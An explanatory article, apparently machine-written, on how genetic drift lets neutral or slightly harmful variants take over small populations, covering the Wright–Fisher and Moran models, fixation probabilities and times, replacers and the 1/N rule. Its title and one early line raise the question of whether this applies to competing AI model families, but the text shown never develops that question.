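# How inferior variants take over small populations by chance, and whether this could happen among frontier AI models

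## Chance and selection in a finite population

Population genetics is the mathematical study of how heritable differences spread or vanish in a population. Its best-known idea is natural selection, in which types that leave more offspring become more common. But the number of offspring an individual leaves depends partly on chance, so the mix of types in any finite population changes randomly from one generation to the next, even when no type has an advantage. Biologists call this genetic drift. In a small population, drift can be strong enough that a type which reproduces less well than its rivals occasionally replaces them all.

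The idea began in 1873, when John Gulick noticed that snails living in nearly identical surroundings could look very different, which is hard to explain if every difference is an adaptation to the surroundings. In 1921 A. C. and A. L. Hagedoorn added that only a small part of each generation becomes the parents of the next, so variety can disappear without any selection. Sewall Wright and R. A. Fisher then supplied the mathematics, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* recounts. This mathematics requires only a population of things that make copies with heritable differences, so it could also apply to a handful of competing AI model families, if one can settle what counts as an individual among them.

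### Ten individuals, one generation at a time

A variant, or type, is a heritable version of a trait that some members of a population carry and others do not. Suppose a population has ten individuals, five red and five blue. Colour does not affect survival or reproduction, so geneticists call the two variants neutral relative to each other. Each season, ten offspring replace the ten parents. Each offspring is a copy of one parent picked at random, and the same parent can be picked any number of times.

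The number of reds in the next generation then has the same distribution as the number of heads in ten tosses of a fair coin. The chance of exactly five reds is only 25%, and the chance of a split of seven to three or more lopsided, in either direction, is 34%. Suppose there are now seven reds. Each of the next ten offspring has a 70% chance of copying a red parent, so the expected number of reds is still seven, and the share has no tendency to return to a half. The number of reds might go to six, then eight, then nine. With nine reds, the chance that all ten offspring copy a red parent is 0.9 to the tenth power, or 35%. If that happens, the population stays red unless blue arises again by mutation or arrives from outside. Red has then reached fixation, meaning that it has replaced all other variants, and blue has been lost.

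In a population of ten split evenly between two variants, one variant takes over after a dozen or so generations on average. Large populations take far longer because the variants' shares change less by chance in each generation. If a variant has share x among N individuals, its share in the next generation has mean x and variance x(1 − x)/N. From an even split, the standard deviation is 16 percentage points among ten individuals and 1.6 points among a thousand.

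### The Wright–Fisher and Moran models

The procedure just described, in which the whole population redraws itself at once, is the Wright–Fisher model. Iglesias-Ramas, Lipani and Allen (2024), in *Population genetics*, an introduction written for physicists, give its rule as a binomial formula. If a variant has share x now, the probability that exactly k of the N individuals carry it in the next generation is

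P(k) = [N! / (k!(N − k)!)] · x^k · (1 − x)^(N − k).

The formula depends only on the variant's current share, not on how it reached that share. In the simulations, which started from an even split, one variant became fixed in every population of ten and in some populations of 100. Larger populations still had both variants when the runs stopped.

The Moran model drops the Wright–Fisher assumption that the whole population is replaced at once, which is true of few organisms. At each step, one individual, chosen with probability proportional to its fitness, reproduces, and one individual chosen at random dies. The population stays at N, and N steps count as a generation. With five reds and five blues of equal fitness, the number of reds rises by one if a red reproduces and a blue dies, which has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. It falls by one with the same probability, and half the time it does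 not change. With a single red among ten, the chance of rising to two is 1/10 × 9/10 = 9%, and the chance of falling to none is the same. The number of reds changes by at most one per step, whereas in the Wright–Fisher model it can jump, so long-run probabilities are much easier to calculate exactly in the Moran model. The main qualitative results are the same in both.

### Why a neutral variant fixes with a probability equal to its share

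Far enough into the future, everyone alive will descend from just one of the ten individuals. In the neutral case, each of the ten is equally likely to be that ancestor, with probability 1/10. If three of them carry a variant, the probability that the ancestor is one of those three is 3/10, and this is the variant's probability of fixation. In general, a neutral variant with i copies in a population of N fixes with probability i/N.

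Averages give the same answer. A neutral variant's expected share stays the same from one generation to the next. Its share eventually reaches either 0 or 1, so its expected final share is the probability that it reaches 1. That probability must therefore equal its starting share.

A neutral variant that begins in a single individual takes over a population of ten 10% of the time, and a population of a thousand 0.1% of the time. Most new variants disappear quickly. A single copy among ten has a 35% chance of leaving no offspring in the next generation. A beneficial variant can be lost in the same way, because it also begins in one individual that may leave no offspring.

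### Types that differ in fitness

A variant's relative fitness, r, is its expected number of offspring divided by that of the resident type, the one already established. Its selection coefficient is s = r − 1. In an example from Iglesias-Ramas and colleagues, purple beetles leave three offspring each and pink ones leave two. Pink then has r = 2/3 and s = −1/3, and the ratio of pink to purple falls from 1 to 2/3 to 4/9 over two generations. Differences in nature are usually much smaller, with s often around 0.01.

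The Wright–Fisher model can include selection by weighting each parent's chance of being copied by its fitness. If the reds have fitness r = 0.9, a 10% handicap, and make up five of the ten parents, the chance that a given offspring is red drops from 50% to 4.5/9.5, or 47%, which is a small change compared with the random variation in the draw.

How much the handicap matters depends on population size. Selection alone would reduce red's share from 50% to 26% over ten generations, a shift of 24 points. With chance alone, the share after ten generations has a standard deviation of 40 points in a population of ten and 5 points in a population of a thousand. Chance therefore outweighs the handicap in the small population but has little effect by comparison in the large one. Calculating the exact probability that the handicapped type fixes requires a separate formula.

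Biologists often describe the calculation without chance as one for an "infinite population". Abrams (2024), in *Infinite Population Models and Random Drift*, argues that this cannot be literal. Evolution is a change in the shares of variants in a population, but shares such as 26% are undefined in an infinite population, because half of it has as many members as the whole. He reads the phrase as a figure of speech for leaving some or all of the effects of drift out of a model.

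### Buri's fruit flies

In 1956 Peter Buri published an experiment that comes close to running the model with live animals. He kept small, isolated lines of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*; *Sampling alleles, genetic drift and effective population size* (Januario, Viol and Rabosky, 2024) puts the number at 212. He started each generation of a line with eight females and eight males drawn at random from the previous generation's offspring. Buri tracked two variants of an eye-colour gene, bw and bw75. A fly carries two copies of the gene, and each of the three possible combinations gives a visibly different eye colour, so he could count the copies by looking. The 16 flies in each line carried 32 copies, starting with 16 of each variant.

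Although all the lines started from the same point and lived under the same conditions, some lost bw75 and others became fixed for it. Lecture slides from the University of Mainz (2013) compare data from 105 of the lines, over 19 generations of about two weeks each, with theoretical curves for 32 and 23 gene copies. The curves show the spread of bw75's share among lines and heterozygosity, the chance that two gene copies drawn at random from a line differ. With n copies, heterozygosity should shrink by a fraction 1/n each generation. Starting from 0.5, it should be about 0.27 after 19 generations with 32 copies and about 0.21 with 23. The curve for 23 copies is based on the finding that Buri's sixteen flies drifted about as fast as 11.5 ideal ones.

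A simulation by Carr (2024), in *Genetic Drift among Populations over Time*, shows the same pattern. Ten Wright–Fisher populations of 100 began with a neutral variant at one half. By generation 150, two had lost it, four had fixed it and four still had both types. The average share across all ten stayed near one half throughout, so the average alone would not reveal the changes in individual populations.

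Nené, Mustonen and Illingworth (2016), in *Evaluating genetic drift in time-series evolutionary analysis*, tested the Wright–Fisher model on an evolving fruit-fly population. They fitted it to the shares of variants across the genome and compared it with a model in which random changes have the same spread whatever the current share. The Wright–Fisher model had the higher likelihood but did not do better on every statistical measure. The fit also gave a population size well below the reported figure of about 1,000. Nené and colleagues connect this low estimate with selection, which also changes shares and looks like extra drift in a fit that assumes no selection.

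This confusion has made drift hard to establish in the wild. In 1947 Fisher and E. B. Ford argued that the yearly changes in a population of tiger moths were too large for drift and must be due to selection. Wright replied that they had no population counts for the years of the significant changes, and that a temporary crash in numbers could have caused those changes. Maxime Lamotte found clearer evidence of drift in the land snail *Cepaea nemoralis*. Across more than 900 populations, small ones differed from each other more than large ones did, as expected under drift, though he accepted that camouflage gave some colours an advantage.

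### Effective population size

Each of Buri's populations had sixteen flies but drifted as fast as an ideal population of eleven or twelve. Real populations usually drift faster than ideal ones of the same size, so geneticists use the effective population size, Ne, which is the size of a Wright–Fisher population that would drift as fast as the real one. N still denotes the actual number of individuals.

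One way to calculate Ne is to divide one by the probability that two individuals picked at random have the same parent, as *Wright-fisher-like models with constant population size on average* (2017) sets out. In the ideal population of ten, that probability is 1/10, so Ne is 10. If one individual in each generation, of either type, has a 50% chance of being the parent of any given offspring, and the other nine split the remaining half equally, the probability of a shared parent becomes 0.5² + 9 × (0.5/9)², or about 0.28. Ne is then 3.6, so the population of ten drifts as if it had fewer than four members. Offspring numbers are also unequal in the Moran model, though less so, because some individuals survive through many births and others die early. Per generation, it drifts about twice as fast as the Wright–Fisher model with the same N.

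A bottleneck, meaning a temporary collapse in numbers, has a similar effect over time. When a population's size changes, Ne is the harmonic mean of its sizes, which is the number of generations divided by the sum of 1/N over those generations. If a population has 1,000 individuals for nine generations and 10 for one, the ordinary average is 901, but Ne is 10/(9/1,000 + 1/10), or about 92. If the collapse lasts for two of the ten generations, Ne falls to about 48. A variant that became fixed by chance during the collapse stays fixed when numbers recover.

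Across species of animals and plants, most of them wild, Ne averages about a tenth of the headcount when estimates account for fluctuating numbers, unequal family size and uneven sex ratios.

### What philosophers dispute

Philosophers of biology disagree about what drift is. In 1984, John Beatty described it as indiscriminate sampling, meaning that physical differences between individuals do not affect who becomes a parent, just as colour does not affect which balls a blindfolded person draws from an urn. Selection is discriminate sampling, in which those differences do have an effect. But Beatty saw that his distinction was hard to apply when the less fit type happens to leave more offspring, because this could be drift or selection with an improbable result.

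Roberta Millstein argues that drift and selection are both processes and should not be identified by their outcomes. If a fitness difference affected reproduction and the worse type won anyway, selection took place and had an unlikely result. Drift, or indiscriminate sampling, can occur in the same population at the same time, as with Lamotte's snails. Denis Walsh, Tim Lewens and André Ariew instead define drift by the outcome, as any departure from what the fitness differences predict, so for them the worse type's victory is drift by definition. Robert Brandon sees a single process of sampling, and calls the part of the result that matches expectation "selection" and the deviation from it "drift". Jessica Pfeifer attributes drift to causes that a description of the population leaves out.

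The probability that an inferior type takes over is the same on all four accounts, because it depends on the numbers and fitnesses that go into the model. The dispute does affect claims that one force beat the other. Hayley Clatterbuck, Elliott Sober and Richard Lewontin argue that it makes no sense to call drift "stronger" than selection in a given population. That would be like tossing a fair coin ten times, getting four heads, and asking how much of the result was due to the coin's fairness and how much to the number of tosses.

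## The probability that a worse variant takes over

In the Moran model, a variant's chance of taking over depends on its relative fitness r, the population size N, and the number of copies i that it starts with. Finding that chance is a version of a much older problem called the gambler's ruin. Two players share a fixed number of coins and bet one coin at a time until one player has them all, and the problem is to find each player's chance of winning. The variant's copies correspond to one player's coins, and the resident type's copies to the other's.

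### The Moran formula, step by step

Suppose a population of five contains one copy of a variant with fitness r = 0.9 and four residents with fitness 1. The total fitness is 4.9, so the variant reproduces with probability 0.9/4.9, or 18.4%. A resident dies with probability 4/5, so the variant rises to two copies with probability 14.7%. The variant disappears if a resident reproduces (probability 4/4.9) and the variant dies (1/5), which has probability 16.3%. In the other 69% of steps, the numbers do not change. The variant is therefore 1.11 (1/0.9) times as likely to disappear as to gain a copy.

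This ratio is the same for any number of copies. With i copies, the total fitness is ri + N − i, and

chance of a rise = [ri / (ri + N − i)] × [(N − i) / N]

chance of a fall = [(N − i) / (ri + N − i)] × [i / N].

The chance of a fall divided by the chance of a rise is 1/r, because the product i(N − i) appears in both expressions and cancels. So among steps that change the number of copies, the variant gains one with probability r/(1 + r) and loses one with probability 1/(1 + r). For r = 0.9 these probabilities are 47.4% and 52.6%, whether the variant has one copy or ninety.

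Let F(i) be the chance of fixation from i copies. A variant with no copies has lost and a variant with N copies has won, so F(0) = 0 and F(N) = 1. In between, the next change leads to either i + 1 or i − 1 copies, so

F(i) = [r/(1 + r)] · F(i + 1) + [1/(1 + r)] · F(i − 1).

Rearranging gives

F(i + 1) − F(i) = (1/r) · [F(i) − F(i − 1)].

Each additional copy thus raises the chance of fixation by 1/r times as much as the previous copy did. The first copy adds F(1), the second adds F(1)/r, the third F(1)/r², and so on. All N increments together must add up to 1, because F starts at 0 and ends at 1. This is the route that Alcalde Cuesta, González Sequeiros and Lozano Rojo (2015), in *Fast and asymptotic computation of the fixation probability for Moran processes*, take to the result for a single copy:

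F(1) = 1 / (1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/r^(N−1)).

Adding up the first i increments, with the usual formula for a geometric series, gives the general result for any r other than 1:

F(i) = (1 − r^−i) / (1 − r^−N).

With five individuals and r = 0.9, the five increments are 0.160, 0.178, 0.198, 0.220 and 0.244. A single copy of the worse variant therefore takes over with probability 0.160, compared with 0.2 for a neutral variant. Two copies take over with probability 0.338, compared with 0.4, and four copies with probability 0.756, compared with 0.8. The last increment, 0.244, is also the probability that a single resident takes over when the other four individuals are copies of the worse variant.

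A second derivation resembles the argument from averages for neutral variants. The expected share of a worse variant falls, but the expected value of (1/r)^i stays constant. A rise of one in the variant's count multiplies this quantity by 1/r, and a fall of one multiplies it by r. A rise is r times as likely as a fall, so the two changes cancel on average. The quantity starts at 1/r and ends at (1/r)^N if the variant fixes or 1 if it disappears. Setting the starting value equal to the expected final value gives the same F(1). Chumley, Aydogmus and colleagues (2016), in *Moran-type bounds for the fixation probability in a frequency-dependent Wright-Fisher model*, point out that the formula has this form in any such process where the odds are the same at every count and a quantity of this kind exists.

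### Worked values

The table applies the formula to a variant that starts as a single copy.

| Relative fitness r | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.032 | 0.00098 | 0.00000095 | 8 × 10^−31 |
| 0.9 | 0.160 | 0.059 | 0.015 | 0.000003 |
| 1 (neutral) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 1.1 | 0.240 | 0.148 | 0.107 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 0.516 | 0.5005 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |

In a population of five, a variant with a 10% reproductive disadvantage is only a fifth less likely to take over than a neutral one. Even a variant that reproduces half as well as its rivals takes over there about 3% of the time. In a population of 100, a 10% disadvantage reduces the chance of takeover by a factor of more than 3,000 compared with a neutral variant.

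Dividing one by the chance of fixation gives the average number of times a variant must arise before it fixes. For r = 0.9, this is about six times in a population of five and about 340,000 times in a population of 100. The calculation assumes that each new copy either fixes or disappears before the next one arises. Many models of long-term evolution assume this too.

### Why the chance collapses for worse variants and levels off for better ones

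The denominator of the formula for F(1) is a sum that gains one term with each additional individual in the population. If r = 2, the terms are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Their sum never exceeds 2, so the chance of takeover never falls below one half. If r = 0.5, the terms in a population of five are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which add up to 31. A sixth individual adds 32, which roughly halves the chance. In a large population, the chance is close to 1 − 1/r for a better variant and close to (1 − r) · r^(N−1) for a worse one, so each additional individual multiplies the worse variant's chance by about r.

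A better variant is at risk of disappearing mainly while it is rare. In a very large population, a variant with r = 1.1 eventually disappears with probability 91% if it has one copy, 39% if it has ten and under 1% if it has fifty. Once it has fifty copies, its chance of taking over is therefore nearly the same whether it has a thousand residents left to replace or a million. A worse variant is more likely to lose a copy than to gain one at every count until the last resident is gone, so the more residents it has to replace, the less likely it is to take over.

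*Formal properties of the probability of fixation* (McCandlish, Epstein and Plotkin, 2013) bases much of its analysis on a relation between a worse variant with fitness r and a better one with fitness 1/r. In a population of size N, the worse variant's chance of fixation is r^(N−1) times the better one's. This is because any sequence of rises and falls that takes a variant from a single copy to fixation contains exactly N − 1 more rises than falls. Replacing r by 1/r swaps the probabilities of a rise and a fall, so it changes the probability of every such sequence by the same factor.

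If a worse variant has fitness r = 0.9, its mirror image has fitness 1/0.9, or about 1.11. In a population of five, the worse variant is 66% as likely to take over as its mirror image, since 0.9 to the fourth power is 0.66. If the two variants arose equally often, the worse one would account for 40% of takeovers. In a population of 100, it would account for about one in 34,000.

A small population also raises a better variant's chance of taking over. The variant with fitness 1.11 has a 10% chance in a very large population and a 24.4% chance in a population of five, a gain of 14.4 percentage points. The worse variant gains 16 points, from almost zero. McCandlish and colleagues show that the two gains are exactly equal in a widely used approximation.

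A harmful variant is so unlikely to take over a large population that a common shortcut sets the chance to zero. This can be misleading over long periods. McCandlish and colleagues note that models using the shortcut may predict that fitness rises forever, when it should level off where mutation, selection and drift balance. They also show that small fitness differences between harmful variants can have large proportional effects on the chance of fixation. In a population of 100, raising r from 0.90 to 0.91 multiplies that chance by 2.7, though only from three in a million to eight in a million. Raising r from 1.10 to 1.11 increases it by just 9%.

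### Kimura's diffusion formula

No one has found an exact formula of this kind for the Wright–Fisher model, but in 1962 the geneticist Motoo Kimura published an approximation that works for it. He treated the variant's share, x, as a continuous quantity that changes by small random amounts, like the position of a particle diffusing in a liquid.

With a selection coefficient s, which is negative for a worse variant, the average change in the share over one generation is about s · x(1 − x). The variance of the change is x(1 − x)/Ne, where Ne is the effective population size. Let u(x) be the chance of fixation from share x. The chance today must equal the average of the chances a generation later, which leads to the equation

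s · x(1 − x) · u′(x) + [x(1 − x) / (2Ne)] · u″(x) = 0,

where u′ is the slope of u and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Dividing out x(1 − x) leaves u″ = −2Ne · s · u′. The slope therefore changes exponentially as the share grows, which is the continuous counterpart of the increments in the Moran model, each 1/r times the one before. Since u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, the chance of fixation from a starting share p is

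u(p) = (1 − e^(−2Ne·s·p)) / (1 − e^(−2Ne·s)).

For a single copy, p is 1/N. This version of the formula is for haploid organisms, which carry one copy of each gene. For diploid organisms such as fruit flies, which carry two, each 2 in the formula becomes a 4. *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance* uses the general version with 4s in its simulations.

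The corresponding approximation for the Moran model contains s where Kimura's has 2s. Novozhilov, Karev and Koonin, in *Biological applications of the theory of birth-and-death processes*, trace the difference to how the Moran and Wright–Fisher models sample individuals, which makes them drift at different rates. The effective size of a Moran population is about half its actual size, so a population of five has Ne = 2.5. With s = −0.1, Kimura's formula then gives 0.162, close to the exact 0.160. For a Wright–Fisher population of five, Ne = 5 and the formula gives about 0.13, because weaker drift makes the worse variant less likely to take over.

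The approximation is less accurate when selection is strong or when the chance is very small. For r = 0.5 in the same Moran population, it gives 0.058, while the exact value is 0.032. For r = 0.9 in a population of 100, it gives 4.8 in a million, while the exact value is 3.0 in a million. Both errors come from defining s as r − 1. If s is instead the natural logarithm of r, the Moran version of the approximation becomes exact.

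Kimura's result also depends on several assumptions:

- **The share changes smoothly.** In a population of five, the share can only be a multiple of 20%. *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, which applies the method to the idea that language spread from one mutation, acknowledges that real shares are discrete. Chumley and colleagues note that the result holds only for large populations whose composition changes in small steps. For stronger selection, they prove that the chance of the fitter type in a Wright–Fisher model lies between two expressions of the Moran form, even if its advantage varies with the mix of types.
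- **The lineage does not change again.** A harmful variant might acquire a second mutation that makes up for the first before it fixes or disappears. *From Bad to Good*, a simulation study of harmful mutations that rise to fixation, uses Kimura's formula as a rough estimate of what drift alone would do, and warns that its simulated populations differ significantly from the idealised ones.
- **The fitness difference stays constant.** A variant that is worse today may be better tomorrow if conditions change.

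Antibiotic resistance shows how much the last assumption can matter. Mutations that make bacteria resistant often slow their growth when no drug is present. *Quantifying the impact of a periodic presence of antimicrobial on resistance evolution* (Marrec and Bitbol, 2018) models a bacterial population of fixed size that is periodically exposed to a drug that stops non-resistant bacteria from dividing. If resistance reduces fitness by 10%, a resistant lineage that is going to die out lasts only about 2.6 generations on average without the drug. If the drug arrives in that time and stays long enough, the resistant bacteria are almost certain to take over, because only they can divide. In the simulations, rapid alternation between drug and no drug greatly sped up the evolution of resistance. The resistant type spread because the drug made it the fitter one, so attributing these takeovers to drift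 would overstate what drift can do.

### How long a takeover takes

Fixation time is the average time a variant takes to replace all others, counting only the cases in which it succeeds. In the Moran model, a neutral variant that starts as one copy in a population of N and takes over does so in N − 1 generations on average, or four generations in a population of five and 99 in a population of 100. Most variants disappear instead. Marrec and Bitbol give the average life of a neutral lineage that disappears as about the natural logarithm of N, or roughly five generations in a population of 100.

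When a harmful variant takes over, it spreads faster on average than a neutral one, even though selection opposes it. It takes exactly as long as a beneficial variant with the reciprocal fitness. In a population of 100, variants with r = 0.9 and r = 1.11 both take 53 generations on average when they fix. In a population of five, these two variants and a neutral one all take close to four generations.

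Takeo Maruyama and Kimura published this result in 1974. According to *Duality, Ancestral and Diffusion Processes in Models with Selection* (2008), they and Warren Ewens showed that a variant takes as long, on average, to rise between two shares of the population on its way to fixation as it does to fall between them on its way to extinction. When a harmful variant falls to extinction, its better rival rises to fixation, so a harmful variant that takes over needs as long, on average, as its better rival would.

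This follows from the argument about successful sequences. Replacing r by 1/r multiplies the probability of every successful sequence by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same. Given that the variant fixes, the number of rises and falls along the way therefore has the same distribution for a fitness of 0.9 as for 1.11. The waits between changes differ, but a variant with fitness r and i copies waits as long for its next change as one with fitness 1/r and N − i copies. Reading a successful sequence backwards and exchanging the two types gives another successful sequence with the same probability, so the total waiting times also match.

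*When the mean is not enough* (2015) derives the match for the whole distribution of fixation times, not just the average, so unusually fast or slow takeovers make up the same share of each variant's takeovers. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) notes that two competing types, each starting from a single copy, have the same average fixation time in any process where the number of copies changes by at most one per step, even if fitness depends on the mix of types.

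Harmful variants that take over do so faster than neutral ones, because the longer a harmful variant stays at an intermediate share, the more likely selection is to push it back. The takeovers that do happen are therefore mostly quick ones, produced by a strong run of luck. For a beneficial variant, *Bridging Wright-Fisher and Moran models* (2024) finds that fixation takes on the order of (1/s) · log(Ns) generations when s is small and Ns is large, so the time grows only slowly with population size. When the population increases from 100 to 1,000, the average takeover time for a variant with fitness 0.9 or 1.11 rises from 53 to 98 generations, while the neutral average rises from 99 to 999.

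A fast takeover is therefore not evidence that the winner was better, because the duration alone is not enough to tell whether the winner had fitness 0.9 or 1.11. Judging which is more likely requires knowing the population size and how often each kind of variant arises.

The symmetry depends on who can replace whom. In the Moran model, a newborn can replace any individual. Alcalde Cuesta, Guerberoff and Lozano Rojo (2026), in *Absorption and fixation times for evolutionary processes on graphs*, study populations in which a newborn can replace only its parent's neighbours on a network. They find that the symmetry holds only on networks that connect everyone to everyone else and on rings. They also calculate that when everyone is connected, even a variant so fit that it does all the reproducing needs an average of 8.3 steps to take over a population of five, rather than the minimum of four,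 because more of its newborns replace its own kind as it spreads.

### Replacers

A variant that did not waste births in this way would have an advantage even if it reproduced more slowly. *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process* (Pecho, Tkadlec and Nowak, 2025) analyses such a variant, called a replacer. In its version of the Moran process, a resident's newborn replaces a random one of the N − 1 individuals other than its parent, while a replacer's newborn replaces a random resident. Replacers still reproduce at a rate set by r.

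With i replacers, the ratio of falls to rises is then (N − i) / [(N − 1) · r] instead of a constant 1/r, so it shrinks as the replacers spread. A single replacer gets no benefit from the new rule, because every other individual is a resident anyway. With r = 0.9, a rise becomes more likely than a fall at two copies in a population of five, and at eleven copies in a population of 100. For an ordinary variant with the same r in a population of 100, a fall is more likely than a rise at every count up to 99.

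The table compares the chance that a single copy with r = 0.9 reaches fixation under the two rules, using the exact formula that Pecho and colleagues derive for replacers.

| Population size N | Ordinary variant | Replacer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.160 | 0.271 |
| 10 | 0.059 | 0.178 |
| 20 | 0.015 | 0.113 |
| 100 | 0.000003 | 0.027 |

At all four population sizes, the worse replacer is more likely to take over than an ordinary neutral variant. A neutral replacer has an even higher chance, which falls roughly as 0.8/√N. In a population of 100, its chance is about 0.08, compared with 0.01 for an ordinary neutral variant. In a population of eight, a replacer could lose more than a quarter of its birth rate and still be as likely to take over as an ordinary neutral variant.

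A worse replacer's chance of taking over still shrinks exponentially as the population grows, but much more slowly than an ordinary worse variant's. Each additional individual multiplies an ordinary variant's chance by about r. For a replacer, the multiplier is r · e^(1−r), and the overall chance is also divided by √N. When r = 0.9, the replacer's multiplier is 0.995, so the exponential part halves after about 130 additional individuals, compared with between six and seven for an ordinary variant. When r = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.82, and the chance still falls quickly.

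In this model r measures only how often an individual reproduces. It leaves out the advantage a replacer gains because all its births come at the residents' expense. A replacer with r = 0.9 is worse at reproducing but may be the better competitor overall, so these results do not mean that drift is more powerful than the standard model suggests. The paper's examples of replacers are certain fruit-fly cells that trigger the death of neighbouring cells lacking their competitive trait, some fungi that direct their attacks at genetically different neighbours, and people trying to spread an opinion who concentrate on those who disagree.

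Replacers are also hard to dislodge once they are common. In a population of five with four replacers at r = 0.9, the one remaining resident takes over with probability 3.9%, compared with 24.4% against four ordinary variants of the same fitness. If rare mutations kept turning each type into the other, the population would spend about seven times as long made up of replacers as of residents. For ordinary worse variants, the ratio would be only two-thirds. In large populations, replacers dominate in the long run as long as r is above 1/e, or about 0.37.

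## When selection is too weak to matter: the 1/N rule

A handicap that only modestly lowers a variant's chance of taking over a population of five can make a takeover almost impossible in a population of 100. Geneticists' rule of thumb is that selection is ineffective when the size of the selection coefficient, |s|, is smaller than about 1/Ne. They call a variant in this range effectively neutral. Crow, in *Darwinian and Non-Darwinian Evolution*, a symposium paper from the early 1970s, credits the idea to Wright and uses it as the "operational definition" of a neutral gene.

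Comparing time scales shows roughly why the threshold lies near 1/N. If a variant has a 1% handicap, the ratio of its numbers to the resident's falls by 1% each generation, so selection needs about 100 generations to change that ratio substantially. Drift takes on the order of N generations to fix or eliminate a neutral variant. In a population of ten, that is about ten generations, in which selection changes the ratio by only about 10%. In a population of 1,000, drift takes about 1,000 generations, far longer than the 100 that selection needs.

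### Deriving the rule from the fixation formula

For a single copy of a worse variant, the Moran formula can be written as

F(1) = (1/r − 1) / (1/r^N − 1).

Let a be the natural logarithm of 1/r, so that 1/r = e^a. When the handicap is small, a is almost the same as |s|. For r = 0.9, for example, it is 0.105. Substituting gives

F(1) = (e^a − 1) / (e^(Na) − 1).

A neutral variant's chance is 1/N, so dividing by it means multiplying by N. For small a, e^a − 1 is close to a, which leaves

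chance relative to a neutral variant ≈ x / (e^x − 1), where x = Na ≈ N|s|.

Population size and handicap now matter only through their product, so a 1% handicap in a population of 100 has about the same effect as a 0.1% handicap in a population of 1,000.

| x | Chance of fixation relative to a neutral variant |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 77% |
| 1 | 58% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 4 | 7% |
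| 10 | 0.05% |

The approximation is worse for large handicaps. McCandlish and colleagues show that its proportional error depends on a but not on population size. For a 10% handicap, the approximation is about 5% too low. In a population of five, where 1/N is a 20% handicap, the approximation gives 54% of the neutral chance and the exact formula gives 61%.

For a better variant, the corresponding multiple of the neutral chance is x / (1 − e^−x), which is 1.05 at x = 0.1. Selection therefore has about as little effect on small improvements as on small defects, which limits how far it can improve a population. *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates* (James and Jain, 2015) studies this limit in asexual populations where most mutations are harmful. A variant that mutates less often has an advantage, but the advantage shrinks as the population's mutation rate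 falls. If each mutation is harmful enough, selection can lower the rate of harmful mutations only to about 1/N per generation, because any further reduction is effectively neutral. Geneticists call this limit the drift barrier.

A similar limit applies to how strongly selection can favor one new variant over another. McCandlish and colleagues prove that a variant with fitness r₁ is less than (r₁/r₂)^(N−1) times as likely to fix as one with a lower fitness r₂, regardless of how either compares with the resident type. If r₁ is 10% higher than r₂, the limit is 1.46 in a population of five and about 12,500 in a population of 100.

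### Why the constant depends on the model

The definition of x depends on the model. It is N|s| in the Moran process, 2N|s| in the haploid Wright–Fisher model, and 4N|s| in the diploid formula from Kimura's *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population* (1962). A variant with a handicap of exactly 1/N therefore has 58% of a neutral variant's chance of taking over in the Moran process, 31% in the haploid Wright–Fisher model and 7% in Kimura's formula.

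Most of this disagreement is about what to count, because Moran populations drift twice as fast as Wright–Fisher ones and diploids carry two copies of each gene. If the threshold is one divided by the effective number of gene copies, x equals 2 at the threshold in all three models, and the variant has 31% of a neutral variant's chance of taking over. For diploids, writers also have to state whether s is the handicap of an individual with one copy of the variant or with two, since two copies often double the handicap.

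A neutral variant that starts as one copy fixes with probability 1/N, where N is the headcount, but the penalty for being worse depends on Ne. *Protein evolution depends on multiple distinct population size parameters*, which is about inferring selection from gene sequences, argues for keeping the two apart for this reason. In a haploid population of 100, a variant with a 1% handicap has 31% of the neutral chance of fixing if Ne is also 100, and 90% if Ne is 10.

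Even with these conventions settled, geneticists use different cutoffs. McCandlish and colleagues report that Kimura required x to be well below 2, while Wen-Hsiung Li accepted anything below 4. *Estimating the proportion of beneficial mutations that are not adaptive in mammals* uses a range from −1 to 1. McCandlish and colleagues conclude that any specific cutoff is arbitrary because the effect of drift fades smoothly. The chance of fixation falls from 95% of the neutral chance at x = 0.1 to 50% at about 1.3 and 1% at about 6.5. Ohta's nearly neutral theory covers variants in this intermediate range. Because Ne is also hard to estimate, the 1/N rule can locate the boundary only to within an order of magnitude.

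### Variants that start common

The figures so far are for a variant that starts as a single copy. In terms of x, Kimura's formula for a worse variant with starting share p is

u(p) = (e^(xp) − 1) / (e^x − 1).

With x = 4, a variant that starts at half the population takes over with probability 12%, which is 24% of the 50% chance it would have if it were neutral. A variant that starts as a single copy has 7% of its neutral chance. With x = 10, a takeover from a single copy is almost impossible, but a variant that already makes up 90% of the population still takes over 37% of the time.

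A variant whose handicap is well above the threshold can thus still have good odds of taking over if it starts common. Even under strong selection, drift mostly determines how a variant's share changes when that share is within about 1/(Ne|s|) of 0% or 100%, according to *Effective fitness under fluctuating selection with genetic drift* (Song and Zhang, 2023). With Ne = 1,000 and a 10% handicap, those ranges are the bottom and top 1%. One type has few individuals in those ranges, so chance in their births and deaths outweighs the fitness difference.

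### Populations that change size

If a population's size fluctuates quickly compared with the time a takeover needs, the harmonic mean of its size can be used as Ne. In the earlier example, where a population collapses from 1,000 to ten in one generation out of ten, Ne is about 92 if the population is haploid. At a constant size of 1,000, a variant with a 1% handicap would have about one 24-millionth of a neutral variant's chance of taking over. With the regular collapses, it has roughly a third of a neutral variant's chance.

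An average is less useful when the population grows or shrinks steadily, because the threshold moves while the variant is spreading. Suppose a haploid population grows from 1,000 to 100,000. For a variant with a handicap of 0.05%, x rises from 1 to 100, so if the variant has not taken over while the population is small, it has almost no chance of doing so later.

Growth helps better variants because each carrier leaves more than one offspring on average, so a rare variant is less likely to vanish. Sarah Otto and Michael Whitlock derived a formula for this case, and *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* compares it with its own results. For a population that starts at 1,000 and grows towards 100,000, at first by 5% per generation, the formula gives a variant with a 1% advantage an 11% chance of taking over, compared with about 2% at a constant size. The variant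 may also change the population's size as it spreads, which leaves no single N to put into the rule. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* analyses this case.

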